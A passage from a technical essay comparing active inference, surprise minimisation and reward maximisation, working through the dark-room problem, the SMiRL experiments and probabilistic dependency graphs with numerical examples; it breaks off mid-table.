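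Kuhn discusses a second version of the maze, from *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, where the agent can leave an arm and correct a mistake. An agent that tries an arm first gets 2 if it was right, and otherwise loses 1 and then gains 1, for a total of 0. An agent that visits the cue first gets 1 for certain. Both choices are worth 1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. If utility is the square root of total reward, trying an arm first has an expected utility of 0.71 and visiting the cue first has 1, so the agent visits the cue. Kuhn concludes that the problem is risk neutrality, not expected utility. But it isn't clear that indifference is a problem here, because entering an arm also shows the agent where the reward is, so the cue gives it no extra information.

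Kuhn finds that, under partial observation, a boundedly rational agent's objective has the same information-gain term as active inference and differs from $G_o$ only by the ambiguity. Subtracting the ambiguity from $G_o$ leaves the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones, which doesn't depend on what the observations reveal. In Kuhn's decomposition, another term rises by exactly as much as the information gain, so the two cancel. Looking one step ahead, the agent is therefore indifferent between a lamp that shows which arm has the reward and one that flashes left or right at random.

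### Exploration and dithering

An agent that doesn't know the rewards faces a similar problem. Sajid and colleagues cite *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue et al., 2020) for the finding that popular methods which treat reinforcement learning as inference make simplifications that can lead to poor behaviour. These methods can ignore the agent's uncertainty about the value of its actions, which results in "dithering".

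For example, suppose that fifty levers each give a reward of 0.5, and a new lever gives either 1 every time or −1 every time, with equal probability. An agent with ten pulls should try the new lever once, at an expected reward of 0, and then use whichever lever is best. The other nine pulls give an average of 0.75 each, so the expected total is 6.75, compared with 5 for an agent that never tries the new lever. An agent that scores levers only by their current expected reward, and adds a bonus for random actions, scores the new lever 0 and the others 0.5. At $\beta = 1$ it tries the new lever with a probability of about 1.2% on each pull, and this probability falls as $\beta$ rises. Its randomness isn't useful exploration, because the chance of trying the new lever doesn't depend on what the agent would learn.

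Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids this because the agent considers how its actions will affect what it knows. But a Bayesian reward maximiser that plans ahead also does this, as the calculation with the levers shows. Their own simulations support this. In a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid game, they compared an active inference agent with a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action directly, and a Bayesian agent, which repeatedly acts on a randomly sampled guess about the environment. When they removed the reward, the active inference agent looked for information and the Q-learning agent didn't, but the Bayesian agent behaved much like the active inference agent.

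They also say that active inference is Bellman optimal for one time step and "Bayes-optimal" for longer horizons. They use "Bayes-optimal" to mean that the agent realises its prior beliefs and minimises free energy, which doesn't guarantee reward. They acknowledge that the resulting balance of exploration and exploitation may not maximise reward.

### Which preferences are allowed?

A designer who wants to use both versions of expected free energy needs preferences over states and over observations that fit together. Champion and colleagues show that this can rule out most preferences over observations. Suppose there are two states and two observations. The first state produces the first observation with probability 0.6, and the second state produces it with probability 0.4. If the designer wants the first observation to have a preferred probability of 0.8, the preferred probabilities of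 the states must satisfy

$$0.6\,C(s_1) + 0.4\,C(s_2) = 0.8, \qquad C(s_1) + C(s_2) = 1.$$

The only solution is $C(s_1) = 2$ and $C(s_2) = -1$, which aren't probabilities. Any mixture of the two states produces the first observation between 40% and 60% of the time, so only preferred probabilities in that range are possible.

If preferences over observations come from exponentiated rewards, this also caps the difference between the two rewards at $\log(0.6/0.4)/\beta$, which is 0.41 at $\beta = 1$ and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. $C$ then cannot reach the large-$\beta$ limit, where all its probability is on the best observation. Da Costa and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by attaching rewards to states.

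The restriction doesn't apply if each state produces its own observation with certainty, or if the agent uses preferences over observations alone. Champion and colleagues stress that both versions have working implementations, but warn that it isn't always possible to convert one into the other.

They prove that $G_o$ is never greater than $G$ when the two sets of preferences are consistent, but leave open whether the choice of which to minimise affects behaviour. An example shows that it can. Suppose the first state always produces a green light, while the second produces a green or red light with equal probability. The designer prefers both states equally, so green has a preferred probability of 0.75. One action leads to the first state for certain, and another leads to it with probability 0.4.

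| Action | $G$ (preferences over states) | $G_o$ (preferences over observations) |
|---|---|---|
| First state for certain | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| First state with probability 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With preferences over states, the agent takes the second action, which comes closer to the even split the designer asked for. With preferences over observations, it takes the first, because that action avoids the ambiguous state and the lights only need to look about right. According to Champion and colleagues, the literature justifies $G$ mathematically but not $G_o$, although $G_o$ is the version that rewards information.

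### Planning as ordinary inference

Active inference theorists want to derive planning from variational free energy, so that one principle covers both perception and action. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) write in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a hand-designed tree search like the recursive scheme "sits uncomfortably" with that aim. They therefore look for a variational free energy whose minimisation produces the right plans.

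They start from an ordinary model of how states and observations follow from plans, and multiply it by the preference distribution and by extra factors they call epistemic priors. One prior gives a plan a weight of $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the states it leads to. Another gives a state less weight if its observations are ambiguous. They prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model is the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity penalty for departing from the original model. They note that the formula for the best distribution over plans was already known. Their contribution is to derive it by standard variational inference.

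The epistemic priors do much of the work. If the agent sees its state, the free energy of a single plan $\pi$ without them is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log C(s)] + D\bigl(q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(s \mid \pi)\bigr),$$

which is expected surprise plus the complexity cost. The entropy term appears only because the prior on plans contains it. This prior also depends on $q$, the distribution that the agent is trying to infer, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins. The same device made the divergence minimiser look like a reward maximiser, by letting the reward depend on the agent's own distribution.

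The derivation also has to deal with the flaw in the optimality variable. With the epistemic priors included, the free energy of a plan with visible states is the sum of two divergences,

$$D\bigl(q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(s)\bigr) + D\bigl(q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(s \mid \pi)\bigr).$$

If the agent can choose $q(s \mid \pi)$ freely, it lowers the sum by shifting its predictions from the true odds towards its preferences. For the even gamble between 0 and 1.8 at $\beta = 1$, the best $q$ gives winning a probability of 0.71. Without the epistemic priors, the probability would be 0.86, as for the optimality variable. If the designer applies the standard repair and fixes $q(s \mid \pi)$ at the known odds, the second divergence is zero and the agent minimises expected free energy.

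Even with the repair, a policy in this framework is still a sequence of actions, so the theorem alone doesn't make the agent Bellman optimal. In the T-maze, the agent would still compare "cue, then left" with "cue, then right" unless the designer also let the second move depend on the cue.

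## When expectations are learned from the agent's own experience

A learned model changes with what the agent observes, unlike the fixed distribution $C$. Suppose the agent in the running example has observed 20 outcomes, of which 18 were $z$, one was $x$ and one was $y$. Its model records these frequencies, so it gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected surprise under $C$ ($\beta = 1$) | Divergence from $C$ ($\beta = 1$) | Expected surprise under the learned model |
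|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 3.00 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.11 |

An agent that minimises expected surprise under $C$ chooses $a$, one that minimises divergence chooses $b$, and one that minimises surprise under the learned model chooses $c$, which has the lowest reward.

The last column does not depend on the rewards. If 18 of the 20 outcomes had been $x$ and one had been $z$, the surprises would be 0.11 for $a$, 1.55 for $b$ and 3.00 for $c$, and the agent would choose $a$. Its choices also reinforce themselves, because each new $z$ makes $z$ more probable under the model.

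A new agent has no observed frequencies, so we give it one imaginary observation of each outcome, which keeps every starting probability above zero, and let it plan three steps ahead. Taking $a$ three times or $c$ three times has a total surprise of $\log 3 + \log 2 + \log(5/3)$, or 2.30. Taking $b$ three times has an expected total of 3.13, because a coin toss is unpredictable. The agent therefore avoids $b$ but is indifferent between $a$ and $c$, although $a$ has reward 1 and $c$ has reward 0. It then aims for whichever of the two it happens to take first.

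### The dark room

If $z$ is the experience of sitting in a dark, silent room, this agent illustrates an old objection to the free energy principle. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise should find such a room and stay there, but animals play and explore. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the objection as a cluster of related concerns, and the relevant one here is which distribution defines the surprise.

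*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) is written as a conversation between Thornton (an information theorist), Friston (a physicist) and Clark (a philosopher). Thornton gives the example of someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch. The scene is surprising unless the person decides that it is an athletics meeting. Thornton's dilemma is that if we let the agent have any interpretation, it minimises surprise by definition. If we allow it no interpretation and take probabilities from the frequencies of its sensations, it should go to the dark room.

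Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model $m$ as well as its sensations. The model includes the animal's body and what evolution has built into it. In a dark room, the entropy of the sensations alone, $H(s)$, is low. But most animals have models that predict rich surroundings, so their average surprise given the model, $H(s \mid m)$, is high there, and they leave. Some cave animals have a different model and stay. Friston and Ao (2011) write in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that this surprise "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". For example, being out of water is a surprising state for a fish.

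In the running example, an agent that always gets $z$ has sensations with zero entropy. Under $C$ at $\beta = 1$, however, each $z$ has a surprise of 1.78, compared with 0.78 for $x$, so the agent leaves if it can. The reply succeeds because $m$ plays the role of $C$, encoding the animal's preference against staying in the dark room. By the exponential translation, an agent that minimises expected surprise under a fixed $m$ maximises expected reward, with $\log m(s)$ as the reward. Da Costa and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that any scheme for optimising an objective can be cast as minimising surprise, by making the optimal values the agent's preferences.

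Thornton still asks where $m$ comes from. He imagines four camera robots that see a pink blob in the corner of a picture of a football ground. All four minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, a second does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that one model will have the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution will select it. Clark objects that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average.

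Low surprise also seems the wrong criterion for choosing between models. A robot that predicts darkness and keeps its lens cap on has no surprise, but its owner would discard it because it takes no pictures. Evolution likewise removes an animal that starves in the dark. Friston could reply that a starving animal soon leaves the states typical of its kind, but he would then be measuring surprise against a distribution that already favours being alive.

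### Optimistic predictions

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories according to which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. They argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone in a dark room can accurately predict it. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The theory has to explain why an accurate prediction of hunger would make anyone get up and eat.

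One answer to the dark-room problem is that people predict that they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's defence of behaviourism. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, and Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the noises of cars and aeroplanes when nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so broad that it is true of any behaviour. The same objection applies to self-prediction, since a theorist can always posit a prior under which the behaviour is unsurprising.

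They also ask why a thirsty person should drink. Drinking would fulfil the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", but the person could also avoid a prediction error by dropping that prediction and expecting to stay thirsty. If the prediction couldn't be revised, only drinking would remove the error, but people on hunger strike or keeping a religious fast do seem to revise predictions like this.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that predictions differ in precision, or the confidence the agent places in them. Some predictions about the body, such as adequate blood sugar, are innate and very precise, and persist through a famine. In a hunger striker, a social expectation has temporarily become more precise than the bodily one. Agents revise other goals in response to evidence. For example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz revises that expectation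 when she finds that she isn't very good at maths.

The reply places people somewhere between a fixed preference distribution and a learned model. A simple formula shows how the two can mix. Suppose the agent starts with $C$, treats it as worth $\kappa$ observations, and has since seen outcome $o$ a total of $n(o)$ times in $n$ observations. Its model is then

$$p_n(o) = \frac{\kappa\, C(o) + n(o)}{\kappa + n}.$$

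With $\kappa = 0$ this is the pure learned model, and it approaches $C$ as $\kappa$ grows without limit. If the agent is confined to $c$ with $\beta = 1$, $z$ becomes more probable than $x$ after 29 observations at $\kappa = 100$ and after 290 at $\kappa = 1000$. An agent released after that point chooses $c$. So finite confidence in an optimistic prediction can delay the choice of the dark room but can't prevent it if the agent stays inside long enough. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* answers the objection by appealing to priors, which it says may be innate, like an aversion to dehydration, or shaped by learning, but only a prior that resists learning guarantees that the animal will keep trying to leave.

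Sun and Firestone object in a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's might be a feast with friends. The theory was supposed to replace beliefs and desires with predictions, and they think the appeal to optimism brings desires back in. They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep watch, but if predictions made themselves come true, that person would drink too much instead of asking friends to prevent it.

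The objection about desires is right, because such an optimistic prediction is really a preference distribution. Pessimistic predictions are not a problem for active inference models, which already separate the forecast $Q$ from the preferences $C$. The letter therefore weakens the claim that prediction replaces desire, but not the models.

### Does a long view help?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), give a different answer to the dark room problem. They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period should accept some surprise now in order to learn, so it leaves the room out of curiosity. They formalise this with expected free energy. Sun and Firestone ask how long the period is, and why people replay a favourite song when they have nothing left to learn from it.

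With a learned model, a longer horizon can even send the agent into the room. Suppose its records show nine $x$, nine $y$ and two $z$, and it must commit to either $b$ or $c$. Over ten steps, the total expected surprise is 7.8 for $b$ and 14.4 for $c$, because $z$ is unfamiliar at first. An agent that plans ten steps ahead therefore chooses $b$. Over 100 steps, the total for $c$ is only 45.3, while the total for $b$ is above 69, because a fair coin's expected surprise is at least $\log 2$ per toss under any model. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead therefore chooses $c$ and accepts the early surprises while its model adjusts. Curiosity doesn't help here, since the agent already knows how the coin behaves. It helps when the agent can discover something that makes later events more predictable.

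### SMiRL, step by step

The agent that Berseth and colleagues built, SMiRL (for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), has a learned model of this kind, and its reward is the log-probability of each new state under that model. Training goes as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent's record holds only the first state.
2. The policy receives the current state, the parameters $\theta$ of the model and the number of states seen so far, and picks an action.
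3. The environment moves to a new state. The agent collects its reward, adds the state to its record and refits the model, choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable.
4. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

For *Tetris*, played on a board four squares wide and ten high, the model stores how often each square has held a block. If a square has been full 10% of the time, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when it is empty and −2.30 when it is full. A rising pile fills squares that are usually empty, so the agent has a reason to clear rows. For simulated robots, the model fits a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to each feature $s_i$ of the robot's pose and motion. Up to a constant, the reward is

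$$-\sum_i \left( \log \sigma_i + \frac{(s_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} \right).$$

If the robot halves the spread of a feature, the first term rises by $\log 2$ and the second stays the same on average. The robot can therefore increase its reward by staying in a narrower range of poses, wherever that range lies.

The policy needs $\theta$ as an input because the same state, such as a board with four full squares, can earn different rewards depending on what the agent has seen so far in the episode. Once the parameters and the count are part of the state, the reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state and the refitting rule determines the next parameters, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

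### What the experiments showed

Berseth and colleagues first reported their results in 2019. They tested SMiRL in unstable environments, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. Besides *Tetris*, they used a haunted house with pursuing enemies, two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid on a cliff edge, a treadmill or a pedestal. They compared SMiRL with ICM and RND, two methods that reward novelty, and with an "oracle" trained on the true task reward.

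In *Tetris*, SMiRL played almost perfectly after 3,000 epochs, with no deaths, matching the oracle. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles and got worse. On the cliff, SMiRL taught the humanoid to brace itself against the ground, while novelty seeking made it jump off. In the haunted house, SMiRL alone didn't explore well enough to find the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early on in exchange for less later, as Seth and colleagues would expect.

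How much SMiRL reduces entropy depends heavily on the environment. In *Tetris*, the estimated entropy of the visited states was 17.1 for a random policy and 5.2 for SMiRL. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, it fell only from 180.0 to 177.1, and in *River Raid* it was higher for SMiRL (274.9) than for the random policy (269.1). Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games.

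The appendix also describes something close to a dark room. In *Doom*, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned it to a familiar starting state. The designers prevented this by making the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, the agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower until it lost, so the designers let the episode continue after each loss. The reward had no term for survival, but the designers removed the ways of lowering surprise that didn't involve surviving. This was reasonable, but it means that their own preferences account for some of the useful behaviour.

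Later researchers have combined surprise minimisation with other objectives. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds the SMiRL reward to an ordinary reward for setting energy prices, and reports that a weight of about 0.12 works best and makes energy use steadier. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* uses a bandit (a simple trial-and-error method) to choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. The bandit favours the objective that lets the agent change its level of surprise more, on the grounds that a random agent has no such control.

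*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) traces SMiRL's weakness to the dark-room problem. Friston's answer to that problem needs evolved priors. SMiRL has none, so in a static maze it can settle into any policy of sitting still. Furutanpey and Dustdar instead reward their agent for learning how the environment behaves and penalise it for noise that it can't learn to predict. In principle, the agent explores until it has learned the dynamics and then prefers calm. They hold the reward fixed within each period of training, so the target doesn't move while the agent learns to reach it. But the reward for learning depends on how often the agent has tried each action, so each updated target still reflects the agent's past.

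Reversing the sign of the reward doesn't make the agent a good explorer either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either play with a display that shows random digits and colours, whose odds it already knows, or inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. They prove that an agent rewarded for surprise under its own forecast always plays, however much weight it gives to the future. An agent that minimised the same surprise would inspect, partly because it learns about the alarm but also because the display stays off.

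### A fixed reward for a moving target

SMiRL's reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, so its agent is a reward maximiser in the technical sense. (One version for complex observations is an exception, because it also learns a compressed description of the states and leaves that description's parameters out of the enlarged state.) A defender of reward can therefore say that two copies of the agent with different pasts have the same goal in different circumstances, just as a hungry person and a full one may have the same tastes.

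However, this function doesn't specify which outcomes are good. If an agent models the frequencies of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and we swap $x$ and $z$ throughout its past and future, every probability moves with its label and the total reward is unchanged. No fixed reward that distinguishes $x$ from $z$ has this symmetry. The enlarged reward specifies a rule by which the agent acquires a target from its history.

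The comparison with hunger fails for a related reason. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of an animal's drives, a meal changes the animal's distance from a fixed ideal state, whereas in SMiRL a new state also changes the ideal. The agent can therefore raise its later rewards by shaping its model so that later states surprise it less, which an agent with a fixed $C$ can't do. In the two-horizon example, the far-sighted agent accepted early surprises from $c$ partly to teach itself to expect $z$.

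### Telling the two apart

Behaviour can distinguish this agent from one with a fixed reward for outcomes. The simplest test is to give two copies of an agent different pasts, one mostly $x$ and the other mostly $z$, and then offer both the choice between $a$ and $c$. Both copies must know what each action does, because fixed-reward agents may also choose differently if one has learned about only one of the actions. If both copies know this, two fixed-reward agents that prefer $x$ both choose $a$, whereas the surprise minimiser with mostly $x$ in its past chooses $a$ and the other chooses $c$.

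Berseth and colleagues similarly placed images of a box pattern or a checkerboard in a *Tetris* agent's record before play began, and the agent built whichever pattern it had been shown. They present this as a simple form of imitation. They also seeded a humanoid's record with eight walking sequences of 256 steps each, which helped it learn to walk with fewer falls. A seeded record works like $C$ with a finite $\kappa$, because the agent's own experience gradually dilutes the seeded data.

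In another test, the experimenter forces the agent to take $c$ for a while and then lets it choose freely. A fixed-reward agent goes back to $a$ as soon as it can, whereas a surprise minimiser stays with $c$ if the forced period was long enough. The minimum length needed for this gives an estimate of $\kappa$.

The clearest test is to offer the agent a change to its own records. Suppose the agent has seen nine $x$, nine $y$ and two $z$, and faces ten steps with $c$ as its only action. It can replace its records with 20 observations of $z$, but doing so incurs a small penalty. An agent with a fixed reward gains nothing from the replacement, so it declines. The surprise minimiser would reduce its total surprise over the ten steps by 14.4 nats, so it accepts any penalty below that.

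## Inconsistency as the quantity to be minimised

An agent can lower its surprise by editing its own records to suit its situation, without changing anything outside itself. Probabilistic dependency graphs are a good tool for studying this because they treat observations, predictions and preferences all as claims that can conflict and that an agent may be able to revise.

Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern introduced these graphs in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) to represent beliefs that disagree. A Bayesian network, the usual tool, gives each variable a single conditional distribution, so someone with two conflicting sources about a variable has to merge them first. A dependency graph avoids this by attaching distributions to the arrows between variables, since several arrows can point to the same variable. Merging too early can lose information. In one of Richardson and Halpern's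 examples, a person's beliefs conflict, perhaps because they have mixed up two definitions of "gun". A compromise would discard both original beliefs, but someone who notices the conflict can look up the law.

### The inconsistency score

Each claim $i$ in a graph gives a distribution $P_i(Y_i \mid X_i)$ for one variable given another, or for one variable alone. It also has a weight $w_i \ge 0$, which expresses confidence in the claim. The score of a joint distribution $\mu$ over all the variables is its total weighted divergence from the claims, and the inconsistency of the graph is the lowest score that any $\mu$ can achieve:

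$$\min_\mu \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Bigl[D\bigl(\mu(Y_i \mid x)\,\|\,P_i(Y_i \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A claim with weight 0 has no effect, while one with infinite weight must hold exactly, because any departure from it makes the score infinite.

Suppose one source says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another says 0.1. With claims $p$ and $q$ about one variable, and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, expanding the logarithms gives

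$$w_1 D(\mu\|p) + w_2 D(\mu\|q) = (w_1 + w_2)\bigl[D(\mu\|\nu) - \log Z\bigr],$$

where $\nu$ is proportional to $p^{w_1/(w_1+w_2)}\, q^{w_2/(w_1+w_2)}$ and $Z$ is the sum of these products before rescaling. The best compromise is therefore $\mu = \nu$, and the inconsistency is $-(w_1+w_2)\log Z$. With both weights equal to 1, each product is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, so the compromise is a fair coin and the inconsistency is $-2\ln 0.6$, about 1.02 nats.

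If we raise the second weight to 3, the compromise moves to a 25% chance of heads and the inconsistency rises to 1.47. As the second weight goes to infinity, the compromise approaches $q$ and the inconsistency approaches the divergence of $q$ from $p$:

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76.$$

Adding a claim or raising a weight cannot lower the inconsistency, because every possible compromise then scores at least as badly as before. Deleting a claim therefore cannot raise the inconsistency.

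### Surprise and training losses

Richardson (2022) shows in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* that surprise is the inconsistency between a model and an observation. Take a model $p$ with weight 1 and an observation that $X$ equals $x$. A compromise distribution $\mu$ that gives any other value a positive probability has an infinite divergence from the observation, so $\mu$ must put all its probability on $x$. The inconsistency is then the divergence of $\mu$ from $p$, which is the surprise, $-\log p(x)$.

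Variational free energy arises in the same way. Suppose that the model $P(s, o)$ covers a hidden state as well as the observation, and add the agent's belief $q(s)$ with infinite weight. The compromise must then follow $q$ and contain the actual observation $o$, so its divergence from the model is

$$\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{P(s,o)} = D\bigl(q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\bigr) - \log P(o).$$

Without $q$, the inconsistency would be $-\log P(o)$, the surprise of the observation. Since adding a claim can't lower the inconsistency, this is another proof that free energy is never less than surprise. For example, suppose the walker thinks rain and sunshine equally likely and hears a forecast of rain, which is right 80% of the time. The surprise of the forecast is 0.69. If the walker ignores it and gives rain a probability of 0.5, the free energy is 0.92. Updating the probability to 0.8 lowers the free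 energy to 0.69.

Richardson derives other common training losses from suitable graphs:

- If the data have infinite weight and the model has weight 1, the inconsistency is cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the data. Training can't change that entropy, so the best model is the same for both.
- Two predictions with bell-curve errors of equal width have an inconsistency proportional to the squared distance between them.
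- A prior over a model's parameters adds the surprise of the chosen parameters, multiplied by confidence in the prior. With a bell-curve prior, this gives the standard penalty on squared parameter values.

In the first case, the entropy is fixed and does not affect the minimisation, but an agent choosing between actions also chooses the entropy of its outcomes. If we give its prediction $Q$ infinite weight and add the claim that outcomes follow $C$, the inconsistency is the divergence of $Q$ from $C$. Minimising it can therefore lead to a different choice from maximising expected reward, as in the running example. For inconsistency to match expected reward, the graph has to represent the preference in another form.

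### Encoding an arbitrary cost

Richardson's method adds a variable $T$ that is always true. For a cost $c(x) \ge 0$, a new claim gives $T$ a probability of being true of only $e^{-c(x)}$ when $X = x$. The higher the cost, the more this claim conflicts with the fact that $T$ is true. If the prediction $p(x)$ has infinite weight and the cost claim has weight 1, the compromise has to follow $p$, so the inconsistency is

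$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl[-\log e^{-c(x)}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_p[c].$$

If rewards have a maximum, subtracting each reward from it gives a cost. The graph then ranks actions in the same order as expected reward. Unlike the probabilities in $C$, the numbers $e^{-c(x)}$ don't have to sum to one.

If the prediction has a finite weight $w$, the compromise can depart from it, and the inconsistency becomes

$$-w \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-c/w}\bigr].$$

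With a single uncertain variable, this inconsistency is lower than the expected cost unless the prediction has infinite weight or every possible outcome has the same cost. Richardson says the graph "squirms", shifting probability towards lower-cost outcomes to reduce the conflict. At $w = 1$, the formula is the negative of the flawed score from control as inference.

Without a forecast, and with rain and sunshine equally likely, the walker's expected loss is 1 with the umbrella and 2 with the raincoat. When the weight on the weather belief is $w = 1$, the umbrella's inconsistency is still 1, but the raincoat's falls to 0.67 because the compromise gives rain a probability of 0.98. The walker therefore chooses the raincoat and expects rain. The umbrella has the lower inconsistency only when $w$ exceeds about 1.64.

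Infinite weights may not be enough to recover the expected loss when a graph has several variables. Suppose one kind of picture is labelled A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Always predicting A has an expected loss of 0.3. Randomly predicting A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has an expected loss of 0.42 but zero inconsistency. Even if the data and the predictor both have infinite weight, the compromise can make the prediction match the label every time, because neither claim requires the two to be independent. Minimising inconsistency therefore leads to probability matching again. Richardson recovers the expected loss by adding a second score, which penalises dependencies that the graph's arrows don't account for, and letting that score's weight grow without limit.

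Minimising inconsistency is the same as minimising expected cost if the trusted claims allow only one joint distribution over everything the cost depends on, and the cost claim has the same finite, positive weight for every action. Richardson thinks that meeting such conditions can require "questionable modeling choices with absolute certainty". Comparing actions in an ordinary decision problem requires the same certainty, because the probabilities are taken as given.

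### Finding and resolving conflicts

An agent with many claims may be unable to tell how inconsistent they are. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) gives the first efficient algorithm for drawing conclusions from these graphs, and it also computes their inconsistency. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the variables have finitely many values and the graph is close enough to a tree. The problem is NP-hard for graphs in general, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm to solve every case.

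Local inconsistency resolution avoids computing the whole score. Richardson (2023), in *The Local Inconsistency Resolution Algorithm*, proposed the method at a workshop, and Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, develop it further. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses which claims to attend to, and how much weight each gets.
2. It chooses which claims it may change, and how freely.
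3. It computes the inconsistency of the claims it is attending to.
4. It adjusts the claims it may change so as to reduce that number.

Attending to fewer claims can lower the measured inconsistency but never raise it, so the agent may miss a conflict. Repairing one conflict can also create another that involves claims the agent is not attending to.

Reducing the inconsistency in a picture classifier has different results depending on what is changed. Suppose a picture has the label "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2. The inconsistency is then $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. Changing the network's parameters to lower it is training, and changing the label to fit the network's output is prediction. Changing the picture until the network gives "cat" a high probability creates an adversarial example, which is an input altered to control the network's output.

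Samiei and colleagues also tested the method on four small random graphs with conflicting claims, letting the algorithm change every claim. Attending to the whole graph removed 99% of the inconsistency on average, while attending to a random half at each step removed 72%. Attending to the whole graph also changed the best compromise considerably, shifting the probability of some event by 0.39 on average. Samiei and colleagues point out that one could remove all conflict at once by making every belief uniform or by deleting every belief, and they measured the shift to check for something like this. But the original claims were random, so the experiment couldn't show whether the revised ones were more accurate.

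### Changing the world, the belief or the preference

The same freedom exists in decisions. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, and Samiei and colleagues build a graph from a belief about the state of the world, the effects of each action, and a utility encoded in the same way as the costs above. They compare the utility claim to a part of the agent called "Faith", who disbelieves bad outcomes and whom the agent can't control. If the belief about the world has infinite weight and Faith's weight is finite, the least inconsistent action maximises expected utility. If their weights are the other way round, the agent judges each action by the most favourable state of the world. (The closed form in Samiei and colleagues' proof omits a leading factor, but this doesn't affect either limit.)

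They then describe three ways to resolve a conflict between how things are and how the agent prefers them to be. The agent can act, which amounts to maximising expected utility; it can change its beliefs, which is wishful thinking; or it can change its preferences and become content with its situation. They compare acting and becoming content to the Serenity Prayer, which asks for courage to change some things and serenity to accept others.

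They object that wishful thinking may lead to more inconsistency later. This is right for an agent that keeps comparing its beliefs with observations. The walker who wore a raincoat and gave rain a probability of 0.98 has a surprise of 4.02 if the day is dry, compared with 0.69 under the original belief.

The argument doesn't apply to preferences, because no observation of the weather can contradict a preference for dry days. If an agent revises a preference to fit its circumstances, the preference will keep fitting for as long as those circumstances last, so looking further ahead makes the revision more attractive. To prevent the revision, a designer has to put the preference outside the agent's control.

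### An agent that may revise its preferences

Suppose the agent in the running example starts with $C$ at an inverse temperature of 1, and may replace it with any other preference distribution $C'$. The replacement incurs a penalty of $v$ times the divergence of $C$ from $C'$, so a large $v$ means that the agent is reluctant to change. Its score for an action is now

$$\min_{C'}\,\bigl[H(Q_a, C') + v\,D(C\,\|\,C')\bigr].$$

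The best replacement is $C' = (Q_a + vC)/(1+v)$, a mixture of the action's outcomes and the agent's original preferences. The table lists the resulting scores, including the one for action $d$, which always produces $y$.

| Action | Reward | $C$ fixed | $v = 1$ | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ ($x$ for certain) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 |
| $b$ (even gamble on $x$ and $y$) | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
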